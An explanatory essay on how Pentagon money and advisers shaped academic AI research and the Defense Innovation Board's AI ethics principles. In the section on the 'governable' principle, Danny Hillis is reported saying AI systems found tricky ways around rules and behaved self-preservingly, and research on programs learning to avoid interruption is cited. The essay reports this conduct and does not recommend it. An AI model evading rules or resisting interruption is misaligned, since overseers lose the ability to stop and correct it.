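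The agency also looks for future managers much earlier in their careers. Its Young Faculty Award pays a junior professor up to $500,000 over two years, and up to $500,000 more for an optional third year. One stated aim in DARPA's *Young Faculty Award (YFA) 2026* is to expose these professors to the Pentagon's needs, and DARPA tells universities that the award will "nurture the next generation of program managers and performers" (performers are the teams it pays). This could steer research more than any single solicitation does. A professor who learns early which problems the Pentagon cares about, and who hopes for another grant, may gradually move toward those problems without being told to.

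ACE's managers, however, were military officers rather than academics. Dan Javorsek, an Air Force colonel, ran the program in 2020, and Ryan Hefron, a lieutenant colonel, ran it later. Universities took part mostly through the laboratories they run for military sponsors.

Once DARPA approves a program, the manager writes the solicitation, which Fisher calls a "meta-grant proposal". Professors choose their own questions in ordinary grant applications, but here the manager has already chosen the question and they propose a way to answer it. DARPA began with a smaller competition, the AlphaDogfight Trials, to find out whether AI could learn dogfighting. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* what their employer, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), did for the competition. APL helped DARPA write the call for proposals and then advised the officials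 who judged them. It also built the simulator, supplied the practice opponents and evaluated the entries. DARPA made the final choices, but few academic advisers take part in so many stages of a military program.

A DARPA manager steers research most directly by choosing teams. Fisher found this very different from reviewing proposals for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of computer science, because the success of the manager's program depends on the teams it hires. A brilliant proposal is of no use to the manager if it doesn't serve the program's goal. For the trials, DARPA chose eight teams, including Lockheed Martin, several small companies and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which is part of a public university in Atlanta.

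The teams then had to beat a series of opponents. APL's simplest opponent, nicknamed Zombie, flew straight ahead at a fixed speed. Its best one used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards or penalties, and learns which actions earn the most. The program trained by fighting earlier versions of itself. Whenever it won often enough, APL's software added a copy of it to the pool of opponents and started training the next version. The software ranked the opponents with the Elo system used in chess, and stronger ones came up more often.

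A dogfight gives a clear score only at the end, which makes learning slow. Designers can speed it up by rewarding useful steps along the way, but DeMay and colleagues warn that this often encourages unintended behavior. APL mostly avoided the problem by starting its programs on easier versions of the fight and gradually making them harder.

Johns Hopkins APL broadcast the finals live on YouTube in August 2020. A program from Heron Systems, a small defense contractor in Maryland, won the tournament and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, according to APL. The recording had more than 440,000 views by 2022.

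The Pentagon did not need to steer anyone toward reinforcement learning. DeMay and colleagues point out that the method had already beaten human experts at Atari games, Go and StarCraft II. Google's DeepMind had built the best-known of these game-playing programs, for civilian purposes. DARPA then paid people to apply the method to fighter jets.

DARPA then divided the main program into four parts (DARPA, 2020). Five teams, again including Georgia Tech's institute, would write the flying software and extend it to fights with two aircraft on a side. The company SoarTech would measure how much pilots trusted the AI. Two contractors would study whether the software could work in much larger battles, and another would supply aircraft. The flying software had to progress from simulation to small drones, and then to full-size aircraft in 2023.

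Tim Grayson, who ran the DARPA office responsible for ACE, said the program was ultimately about "teaching humans to trust autonomy". For the program, researchers at the University of Iowa flew pilots in a jet trainer and recorded their physical reactions while software controlled the plane. DARPA said it wanted to measure and calibrate trust as well as increase it. These aims can conflict, because calibrating trust means lowering it when the software is unreliable. None of the program's four parts covered law or ethics, although DARPA has brought ethicists into some of its other programs.

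The software reached a real jet slightly early. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that developers loaded it into the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the teams began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to flying nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights.

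The last step is to hand the results to one of the armed services. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported in 2024 that the tests would help the Air Force develop Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed ones. The service expected to field more than a thousand of them within a decade. By July 2026, according to DARPA (2026), the Air Force was flying AI on ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. A follow-on program will use these jets to prepare AI for fights beyond visual range. Its outgoing manager at DARPA, James Valpiani, came from the intended customer, the Air Force, where he had commanded the Test Pilot School when it helped run the X-62A dogfights.

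The academic partners that Kohler lists, Johns Hopkins and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, did much more than advise. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* describes software that APL wrote to let different teams' programs fly the X-62A. When the secretary of the Air Force rode in the jet in May 2024, APL's own algorithms did some of the flying. APL thus helped build the weapon technology and show that people could test it safely. In none of these accounts did an academic limit what the Air Force may do with the technology.

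### The Air Force at MIT

Most DARPA programs end after a few years, but some military partnerships with universities have no obvious end. In 2019 the Air Force and MIT set up an AI Accelerator. The Air Force planned to spend $15 million a year on at least ten research projects, according to Campus Technology's *MIT, Air Force Launch AI Accelerator* (2019).

In the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator, officers and enlisted airmen work in teams with MIT professors, students and researchers from Lincoln Laboratory. The program says it has grown to more than 20 projects, and its list includes software agents for diplomacy, the analysis of high-speed aircraft, and AI models that help interpret intelligence and surveillance data.

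The Accelerator can also influence researchers who take no military money, because it publishes problems in areas that matter to the Air Force for anyone to work on. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes the wider program as a way to expand America's "competitive advantage" in both defense and civilian life. A good public problem attracts graduate students who need something to work on, and a student may spend a year on an Air Force priority without ever applying for a Pentagon grant.

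Academic researchers may also influence the military. *Air Force Test Pilot School Collaborates with DAF-MIT AI Accelerator* (Epperly and Rodriguez, 2025) reports that the Accelerator taught a two-week AI course at the school in August 2025. The students included people who work on the F-35 fighter and the MQ-9, an armed drone. Test pilots and engineers help decide whether a new system is safe enough to fly, so teaching them what can go wrong with AI might do more for safety than another research paper. However, nobody has published evidence that the course changed any tests.

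The Accelerator is an agreement between the Air Force and MIT itself, so it gives the Air Force the kind of institutional endorsement that MIT's president refused to give missile defense in 1985. The two sides renewed it for five years at a ceremony in May 2024, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Accelerating Into the Future*. The Air Force's chief of staff and Daniela Rus, the head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, attended.

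### How much of the money is military?

In the 2024 fiscal year, the Pentagon provided 44% of the federal money that American universities spent on computer science research, and NSF came second with 35%. These figures come from *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures*, a table from NCSES, the government's statistics center for science and engineering. The table also shows how federal funding differs between fields.

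| Field | Federal money, $ millions | From the Pentagon, $ millions | Pentagon share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerospace engineering | 1,580 | 1,064 | 67% |
| Electrical engineering | 3,231 | 1,939 | 60% |
| Computer and information sciences | 2,597 | 1,151 | 44% |
| Mathematics and statistics | 727 | 202 | 28% |
| Physics | 2,208 | 496 | 22% |
| Biological and biomedical sciences | 12,589 | 506 | 4% |
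| All fields | 64,640 | 10,174 | 16% |

NSF would have to more than double its computer science spending to replace the Pentagon's money in the field, so the warning from Quantum Scientists for Disarmament about dependence on military funding has some merit.

The 44% is only a rough guide to AI, though, because the survey has no separate line for AI and the table leaves out money from companies, which matters a great deal in this field. NSF's *Higher Education Research and Development Survey* excludes federally funded research centers such as Lincoln Laboratory, but Johns Hopkins counts APL as part of the university, so a good deal of the Pentagon's share goes to full-time military researchers. An ordinary computer science department may therefore depend on the Pentagon much less than the total suggests. The figures also predate the cuts and new conditions that the government imposed on university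 research from 2025.

Carnegie Mellon is one of the universities most dependent on Pentagon money. It got 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to a 2023 university presentation cited in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024). The paper adds that only two universities received more Pentagon money.

Carnegie Mellon's main safeguard is a 1988 policy on secrecy. Academic departments normally accept research money only if they are free to publish the results. The policy allows restricted military work in separate, semi-autonomous units, and in academic departments by exception. It protects students who need to publish, but because armies can read published papers too, it has little to do with how anyone uses the research.

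Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists have also debated a distinction between weapons research and other military research. Widder and colleagues think the scientists defined weapons research too narrowly. Crusher, a driverless military vehicle that the university developed, counted as non-weapons research because the university did not mount any weapons on it. The distinction has some meaning, since armies use vehicles to carry supplies as well as guns, but the university would not decide what Crusher carried.

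### What the Pentagon asks for

Widder and colleagues studied the Pentagon's solicitations to learn how it describes the research it hopes to buy. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations, dating from late 2007 to late 2023, from the federal government's public grants website. Of these, 9,292 came from the Pentagon, and the researchers kept the 7,187 that were PDF files.

They used software to decide what to read closely. A database let them search by keyword, date and agency. Another program grouped solicitations whose titles differed by only a few characters, usually because an agency had reissued an old call with a new year. They also used a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages into themes based on which words tend to occur together, and settled on 40 themes. Their conclusions come from interpreting the documents they chose, and they did not try to measure how common each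 pattern was.

Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research", which in Pentagon budgets means research with no specific product in mind, gives academics moral cover. They argue that the Pentagon's calls for such research are full of military purposes.

Several Pentagon funding programs link academic research to military needs. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, which supports individual professors, invited "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security. The fellowship also aimed to train students for defense work. In a program for historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office suggested that research on laser sensing could help to aim artillery. A third program, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", offered funding for basic research and a path to more for applied work.

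These examples show that the Pentagon expects a military benefit from basic research, which it has never hidden. They are weaker evidence that the money changes the research. A mathematician can add a paragraph about artillery to a grant proposal and then prove the theorem she had already planned to prove. Widder and colleagues think that writing such paragraphs trains people to think like the Pentagon. That is plausible, particularly for students learning to choose research problems, but we can't learn from a solicitation what researchers did after they received the grant.

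Widder and colleagues also noticed a recurring argument, which they call the "one small problem" caveat. An official praises a technique, admits that it does not yet work under realistic conditions, and asks for research to fix this. In 2011, for example, officials wanted to improve on game theory because it describes "emotionless geniuses" instead of ordinary people. Ten years later they praised reinforcement learning for its success at chess and Go but doubted that it would work on practical problems. The researchers argue that each round of research justifies the next.

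ACE fits this description well. After AI won in a simulator, DARPA paid for tests in a real jet. When those succeeded, DARPA moved on to fights beyond visual range. In 2026 Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI performs well and deserves trust.

But almost any request for research money has this form. A cancer researcher also says that a treatment is promising and needs more work. To show that the Pentagon uses the argument differently, Widder and colleagues would need to compare it with civilian agencies. They had the material, because the documents they first downloaded came from across the federal government, but they set the civilian ones aside.

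The study's most useful evidence comes from following three programs over many years: the Vannevar Bush fellowships; MURI, which funds teams from several disciplines; and Minerva, which funds social science. In the late 2000s, MURI officials often described problems in terms of control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as aircraft stable. Around 2012 they turned to big data and networks. After 2021, AI appeared almost everywhere, including in calls for proposals about materials science.

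The fellowship's section on neuroscience changed the most. In 2016 officials asked for research to help soldiers cope with lack of sleep and too much information, and for brain-machine devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years they wanted neuroscience to inspire new kinds of AI and the devices to connect soldiers to AI systems. This gave professors who needed the money a clear reason to change the direction of their research.

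Officials also changed their minds about deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies almost all current AI. In 2017 and 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility" and doubted that a method needing so much data could control military systems. Several solicitations ruled it out. From about 2020 they treated the spread of AI as inevitable, sometimes on thin evidence. In a 2020 solicitation, they cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads" when such cars were still in limited trials, but admitted that tiny changes in conditions could defeat deep learning.

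Widder and colleagues overstate this change when they write that the military considered deep learning wholly unsuitable until about 2020. About ten years earlier, DARPA's Deep Learning program supported research at Stanford on neural networks for language. Project Maven was using deep learning on drone footage by 2017. Officials in some programs did have the doubts that Widder and colleagues quote, but the Pentagon as a whole did not.

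The researchers found that DARPA stated military purposes much more openly in its calls. In 2010 the agency wanted a "smart camera" that could watch a scene and predict what people would do next. An illustration showed a boy carrying a box up to a soldier. By 2022 it was asking for a more modest system that would learn with the help of a human analyst. In 2019 the office that ran ACE asked for technologies that would give the United States "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance".

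The study's main limit is that it covers requests for research, not the research itself, so it does not show who won the money or what they did with it. Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative and suggest studying the contracts as well. They are also open about having a point of view. Suchman was already criticizing Strategic Computing in print in 1984. Gururaja, who works at Carnegie Mellon, says military money pays for part of his research, though not for this study. At least in his case, that money did not prevent him from publishing a sharp attack on its source.

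### Did the money change the field?

Historians of physics have argued about a similar question since the 1980s. In his article *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman claimed that military money redirected American physics after the Second World War. Physicists moved toward devices and techniques that the armed forces could use, such as lasers and atomic clocks, and away from understanding nature for its own sake. They believed they were choosing their own problems, but in Forman's view they had lost control of their field.

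Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990). He accepted that the military had paid for much of postwar physics and that this mattered, but he thought Forman was comparing postwar physics with an ideal that had never existed. In his view, physics is whatever physicists do at a given time, and every generation does it with somebody's money and for somebody's purposes. Kevles also saw physicists as active partners who helped design the system that supported them.

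The early history of AI seems to favor Kevles, because there was hardly any earlier AI for the military to corrupt. Physics was centuries old when the Pentagon began funding it, so Forman could at least compare the field before and after. AI got its name in 1955, and DARPA was paying for its main laboratories within ten years.

Widder and colleagues also provide some support for Kevles. They describe a "mutual enlistment" in which the Pentagon influences academics, but academics also shape what the Pentagon asks for. New techniques tended to appear in solicitations shortly after they became fashionable in universities. In 2013, for example, Minerva officials changed the phrase "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then popular with computer scientists.

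Deep learning is an even better test of whether the Pentagon steers AI research, because much of it developed outside the Pentagon's influence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, left Carnegie Mellon for the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on military funding. In 2012 he and two students built a neural network that won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and companies and universities around the world soon adopted the approach. Officials who disliked deep learning in 2017 later came to accept it. If the Pentagon had controlled the direction of AI, they should have been able to slow it down.

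Forman could reply that Hinton's career supports his argument, because it shows that a different kind of AI research was possible and that at least one important researcher thought he had to leave the country to do it. We can't know how many others stayed and chose more acceptable topics. The Pentagon's influence was probably greater before about 2012, when companies began spending heavily on AI and gave researchers another source of money.

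The clearest evidence for Forman's argument is about how researchers work. Gururaja and others, cited by Widder and colleagues, interviewed researchers who study how computers process human language. They found that the Pentagon had once supported this field patiently and later pushed it toward benchmarks, standard tests on which teams compete for the best score. Benchmarks let a funder see quickly whether its money is producing progress, but they also encourage researchers to work on whatever the test measures. Civilian AI researchers now compete on benchmarks all the time, so a habit the Pentagon encouraged has spread far beyond the people it pays. The AlphaDogfight Trials also used this approach, with eight teams competing for points in the same simulator.

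A better test would follow individual researchers, comparing professors who narrowly won a Pentagon grant with those who narrowly missed one. Pentagon agencies keep records of the proposals they reject, so someone could do this. If the winners' later papers moved toward military topics and the losers' did not, it would be hard to attribute the difference to trends in the field. Kevles might still object to calling this a corruption of AI, but the comparison would show how much the grants had changed what researchers study.

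If Pentagon money changes what academics study, it also matters which topics they move to. The helicopter program that Fisher started pushed computer scientists toward software that is harder to hack, which civilians need as much as armies do. The officials who complained about the fragility of deep learning were asking for AI that fails less often, with firmer guarantees about its behavior. A professor who changed topics to get that money may have ended up doing safety research.

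## How did outside advisers come to write the Pentagon's AI ethics principles?

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Software would pick out vehicles, buildings and people in the footage, and analysts would check what it found. Google worked on the project as a subcontractor. In a letter quoted by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Google employees called it "not acceptable" to help the military with surveillance "and potentially lethal outcomes".

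In May 2018 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want limits on autonomous weapons, published an open letter supporting the employees. Lucy Suchman, who later helped study the Pentagon's grant calls, wrote it with Lilly Irani of the University of California, San Diego, and Peter Asaro of the New School in New York. More than a thousand academics and researchers signed it. They believed that software that labels objects in drone video was a short step from software that decides whom to kill. They asked Google to leave Maven, stay out of all military technology, keep its users' personal data away from military operations, and support an international ban on autonomous weapons.

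Google said in June that it would let the contract lapse. In July the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, its advisory panel of executives and academics, to propose ethics principles for military AI. The board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google and was still a director of its parent company. Another member, Milo Medin, was a Google vice president.

The timing suggests that the protest prompted the request, but the board linked its work to a defense law that told the head of the Pentagon's new Joint AI Center to develop ethical policies. The president signed that law in August, a month after the request, though Congress was already working on it by the time of the request. The evidence is stronger that officials wanted to win back reluctant engineers. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) described reassuring the public, including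 possible partners in Silicon Valley, as one aim of the guidance. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the board's executive director, Josh Marcuse, wanted engineers who objected to the Pentagon's approach to become "active participants" in keeping it ethical and safe.

### The board and its experts

The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list twelve voting members at the meeting that approved the principles. At least five of them worked at universities:

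- Michael McQuade, vice president for research at Carnegie Mellon
- Daniela Rus, head of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory
- Richard Murray, a control engineer at Caltech
- Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who studied how people work with robots at Duke
- Adam Grant, an organizational psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania

The others included the computer designer Danny Hillis and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. By September 2020, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy had joined them, according to the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020).

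McQuade presented the principles to the board. His university got a large share of its research money from the Pentagon, and Inside Defense's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019) noted that the university also ran the Software Engineering Institute under a Pentagon contract. He therefore knew a good deal about military engineering and had a reason not to antagonize the Pentagon.

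None of the members was a professional ethicist, so the board brought in Heather Roff, who had written about the ethics of autonomous weapons for years and worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. WBUR's *Why the Pentagon wants AI without guardrails* (2026) introduced her as the primary author of the principles. But the supporting document for the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* credits both Roff and the members of the board's science and technology subcommittee, without specifying who wrote which principle. MITRE, a nonprofit government contractor, assessed how the Pentagon tests AI, and the board printed MITRE's findings in an appendix.

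The consultation began inside the Pentagon in August 2018, when officials from about 25 organizations formed a working group that met monthly and included allied governments. Between January and April 2019, the board held closed meetings with outside experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It planned a public session alongside each closed meeting but had to cancel the one at Harvard because a federal government shutdown kept it from publishing the legal notice required for a public meeting.

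The supporting document lists 38 people who attended the closed meetings, more than half of whom held university posts. They included Yann LeCun of Facebook and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Rebecca Crootof, who later became DARPA's visiting ethics scholar. The board also invited critics, including Suchman and an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. The campaign also spoke at Stanford's public session, where each speaker had up to five minutes, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* (2019). McQuade said the board had heard from people who believed there was no ethical use of AI.

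In *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military*, Maderer (2019) interviewed David Danks, a Carnegie Mellon philosopher who co-hosted the university's session. Danks hoped to help the military reach its goals more ethically, and thought nobody could do that while "sitting on the sidelines". He admitted that helping risked making the university complicit in abuses, and he also wanted oversight and vigilance. He worried less about robot soldiers than about software that sorts intelligence. For example, an officer might bomb a hospital because a program had mislabeled the building. Danks said he would be shocked if something like that had not already happened.

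The military had a chance to object before the board voted. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians questioned a draft, and the board used their comments to avoid "compromising mission effectiveness". It also held a classified session to look for weaknesses in the principles, and a tabletop exercise in which participants applied them to realistic situations. The board began with 25 draft principles, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*, and ended with five.

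### What the five principles mean

The principle called "responsible" means that people answer for what military AI does. The board described three layers of responsibility. The first falls on the people who design, buy and test a system, and the second on the commanders and operators who use it in combat. The third applies after the fighting, when the military can punish individuals and the United States can be held responsible under international law. The board also said that commanders must understand a system well enough to make an informed choice to use it.

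"Equitable" means taking care to avoid unintended bias in a system. AI researchers usually call this fairness, but the board avoided the word because the Pentagon does not want fair fights and instead seeks enough of an advantage to deter enemies from starting one. The board also pointed out that some bias is useful. A targeting system, for example, should be biased toward enemy fighters and away from civilians.

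Most of the board's examples of unwanted bias involved administrative decisions. Software trained on past promotions might keep favoring the same kinds of officers. In Idaho, a judge had ruled against a formula for disability benefits that relied on flawed data. The board thought the principle might matter more outside combat than in it, since the military already intends to harm its enemies. This emphasis was odd, because the people in Danks's hospital would also be victims of an unintended error.

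A system is "traceable" if experts can examine its workings, history and data. The board recommended "datasheets", an idea from the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in which the people who assemble a dataset record how they collected it and what others should use it for. The board also suggested keeping logs of who used a system and why.

To make AI "reliable", the Pentagon has to define what a system is for and keep testing it for that purpose as long as it is in service. This is hard with software that keeps learning, because its behavior may change after it passes a test. The board wanted stricter testing when lives are at stake.

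"Governable" means that a system can detect when it is going wrong, and that a person or an automated mechanism can stop it. This was the only principle that the board amended in its public meeting on October 31, 2019. Hillis warned that AI systems he had built found "very tricky ways around the rules" and sometimes behaved in self-preserving ways. The draft called for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems. According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019), Hillis felt strongly that it should include the word "human". He had dialed in, and according to the minutes, technical difficulties made the discussion challenging. The members settled on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and then passed all five principles unanimously. Members of the public could comment only after the vote, for two minutes each.

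The text includes the word Hillis wanted, but it doesn't require that a person be able to stop the system, because an automatic cutoff is enough. Medin said the cutoff could be ordinary software or hardware instead of more AI. Breaking Defense compared this to the mechanism on old fighter planes that kept the machine gun from firing when a propeller blade was in the way.

The principle does not require a complete off switch either. The board explained in a footnote that the military has weapons it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". Schmidt said there was a line the military should not cross and spoke of keeping a "human in the loop", but the board conceded in its supporting document that humans cannot be in the loop all the time.

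### What the Pentagon changed

The board could only make recommendations, and the Pentagon rewrote every principle before adopting them on February 24, 2020. This table compares the board's text with the official text in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Pentagon, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use appropriate judgment and are responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" use appropriate judgment "and care" and are responsible for development, deployment and use |
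| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias, in combat or non-combat systems, that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | AI engineering is advanced enough for "technical experts" to understand the systems | The Pentagon develops and deploys AI so that "relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | Systems have a defined "domain of use" and undergo tests of safety, security and "robustness" | AI has defined "uses" and undergoes tests of safety, security and "effectiveness" |
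| Governable | Systems can avoid "unintended harm or disruption"; "human or automated" shutdown for "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | AI can avoid "unintended consequences"; ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that show "unintended behavior" |

The Pentagon also changed "should" to "will" throughout and "AI systems" to "AI capabilities". In its announcement, it gave no reasons for any of the changes.

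Some of the changes made the principles stronger. Replacing "should" with "will" turned advice into a commitment. "Relevant personnel" can include the soldiers who operate a system as well as the engineers. The new version of "traceable" applies to each piece of AI, while the board's version described the state of a whole engineering field. "Unintended consequences" covers more than harm and disruption.

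Other changes weakened the text. Removing "outcomes" gives an officer who used a system carefully more room to deny responsibility for a disaster. "Minimize" accepts that some unintended bias will remain, which is realistic but easier to meet. "Effective" is a weaker standard than "robust", because a system can do well in ordinary tests but fail when conditions change or an enemy interferes with it. Dropping "escalatory" removed the principles' only reference to the danger that fast-moving AI could make a conflict worse, although "unintended behavior" is broad enough to include escalation.

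The Pentagon also dropped "human or automated", the one change that an adviser had won in public, after less than four months. The official wording on shutdown is almost the same as the draft that Hillis had objected to.

### Whose ideas were they?

Outsiders wrote the principles, but much of the content was already military policy. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons had required designs that let commanders use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Defense Innovation Board extended this standard to all military AI. The laws of war already made people, not machines, responsible for attacks, and the Pentagon already tested its weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019) says that board members meant the principles to cover only new questions that existing rules might miss.

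In 2016 Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, wrote a paper about "meaningful human control", the standard that many campaigners prefer. The board borrowed the paper's idea of several layers of responsibility but kept the Pentagon's word "appropriate". American diplomats had defended that word in 2016, arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon, the mission and how close civilians are. This argument is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to the military. Suchman complained that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations and called the principles "a bit of an ethics-washing project", as Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT Media Lab researcher, similarly charged that the principles served as cover.

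The academic contribution is clearer in the principles on bias and shutdown. The board distinguished good bias from bad, citing a 2017 paper by Danks and Alex London, another Carnegie Mellon philosopher whom it interviewed. Its advice on shutdown drew on work by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford, who showed how to design a program's learning process so that it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. A program may otherwise learn to do so if it loses rewards whenever an operator interrupts it.

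The academics deserve partial credit for proposing something the military would not have done anyway. The Pentagon would probably have adopted some principles without them, because companies were publishing their own and the Pentagon's AI strategy had promised a set. Those principles might have covered bias and data less. But most of the specific academic ideas, such as datasheets, appear only in the supporting document, not in the Pentagon's official text.

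Some members of the public asked for a ban on autonomous weapons. The board acknowledged this in a footnote and referred readers to an appendix on the laws of war. The appendix does not discuss a ban, but it explains that such weapons can be legal because the law requires people, not weapons, to make legal judgments. The principles could allow a weapon that chooses its own human targets, as long as people remain responsible for it.

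The board also made twelve recommendations for carrying out the principles, all of which left the Pentagon to check its own compliance. The Joint AI Center, which was supposed to speed up the military's use of AI, would also review whether the military was following the principles. Outsiders could give their views at an annual conference, and universities would get Pentagon money to study AI safety.

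This is partly because the Pentagon had asked for principles for using AI in combat and elsewhere, not for advice on whether to use it. In the shorter report that it voted on, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that it had not designed the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

Defenders of the board reply that principles an institution accepts can do more good than a prohibition it ignores. The Future of Life Institute's *Comments for DIB meeting* (2019) called the board's role "a critical next step," even though the nonprofit was behind the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* predicted that the Pentagon would carry out many of the recommendations although it did not have to. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called the principles a milestone but said the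 hard part, putting them into practice, was just beginning.

This is a good reason to write modest principles, but it does not show that the board asked for as much as it could get. In August 2019, for example, two scholars with ties to the Air Force proposed an AI system that could help launch nuclear weapons if an attack disabled the country's leaders. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Jack Shanahan, the head of the Joint AI Center, both said publicly that they personally opposed deploying such a system. The board mentioned their opposition in a footnote but proposed no rule against the system, though a ban that both men already supported would have been hard to dismiss as unrealistic.

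## Did the principles change military practice, and did they survive?

The Joint AI Center had to turn the five principles into something engineers and buyers could use. It put Alka Patel, who had come from Carnegie Mellon, in charge of AI ethics policy. She began by training a small group of the center's staff. In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, told the whole department that the principles applied to all its AI, from weapons to office software. A year later she signed an implementation plan with more than sixty tasks, each assigned to an office.

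By then the Pentagon had merged the center into a larger Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Diane Staheli, who led the new office's work on responsible AI, came from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. So people from university defense laboratories helped carry out the principles as well as write them.

Many of the tasks in the plan were to produce more documents, such as guidance and training courses. One of the most practical results was a toolkit, which the office put online in November 2023. A project team using it writes down what its system is for and who could get hurt, decides how to measure those risks, and keeps checking the system after it enters service. An engineer can do much more with these steps than with the word "reliable". But the process is voluntary, according to the toolkit, and a manager who is behind schedule can skip it.

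The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, came closer to changing what the military bought. In 2021 it published guidelines for its AI contractors, which Carol Smith of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped write. Before work starts, the unit and the company have to settle who owns the data, who is responsible for the system, and how to return to the old way of working if it fails. Bryce Goodman, who also helped write the guidelines, said that not every proposed project passed. There is no public list of rejected projects, so outsiders can't tell how many the unit would have turned down anyway as impractical.

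Government auditors have reviewed military AI several times, mostly looking at how the Pentagon manages it. In 2020 the Pentagon's inspector general found that some AI projects had neglected basic security, such as strong passwords. In June 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Pentagon still had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. Contracting officers who wanted to apply the principles therefore had no common instructions to follow, more than three years after the Pentagon adopted them.

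Evidence from military operations is even harder to interpret. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that software from Project Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. She said people checked every suggestion. Such checks fit the "responsible" principle, but both the laws of war and Maven's original design already called for them.

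### The directive on autonomous weapons

The principles gained more force in January 2023, when the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The directive covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The revision added that any AI in such a weapon must be consistent with the five principles and with the implementation plan. Most of these weapons need approval from senior officials before development begins and again before the military fields them, so a program office can't ignore the requirement as easily as it can ignore a toolkit.

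The directive also contains engineering requirements. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from an operator. These rules could change how someone designs a weapon, but they date from 2012, so the academics who worked on the principles cannot take credit for them.

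The directive has large exceptions. It exempts some defensive weapons that an operator supervises, including those that shoot down incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Officials stressed in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular kind of weapon. The Pentagon has not published a list of the weapons that passed or failed the review. The review may have stopped a dangerous weapon or discouraged engineers from proposing one, but the public record doesn't show either.

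Officials used the policies to reassure people. In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and said the Pentagon would keep to its responsible and ethical approach. This is one of the signs of legitimacy described earlier, but it doesn't show that the reassurance was false, because a department that reviewed its weapons carefully would have said the same thing.

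### The political declaration

In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States proposed an international declaration on military AI. Much of it repeats the Pentagon's principles almost word for word, including the one on being able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. By the end of 2024, nearly sixty states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

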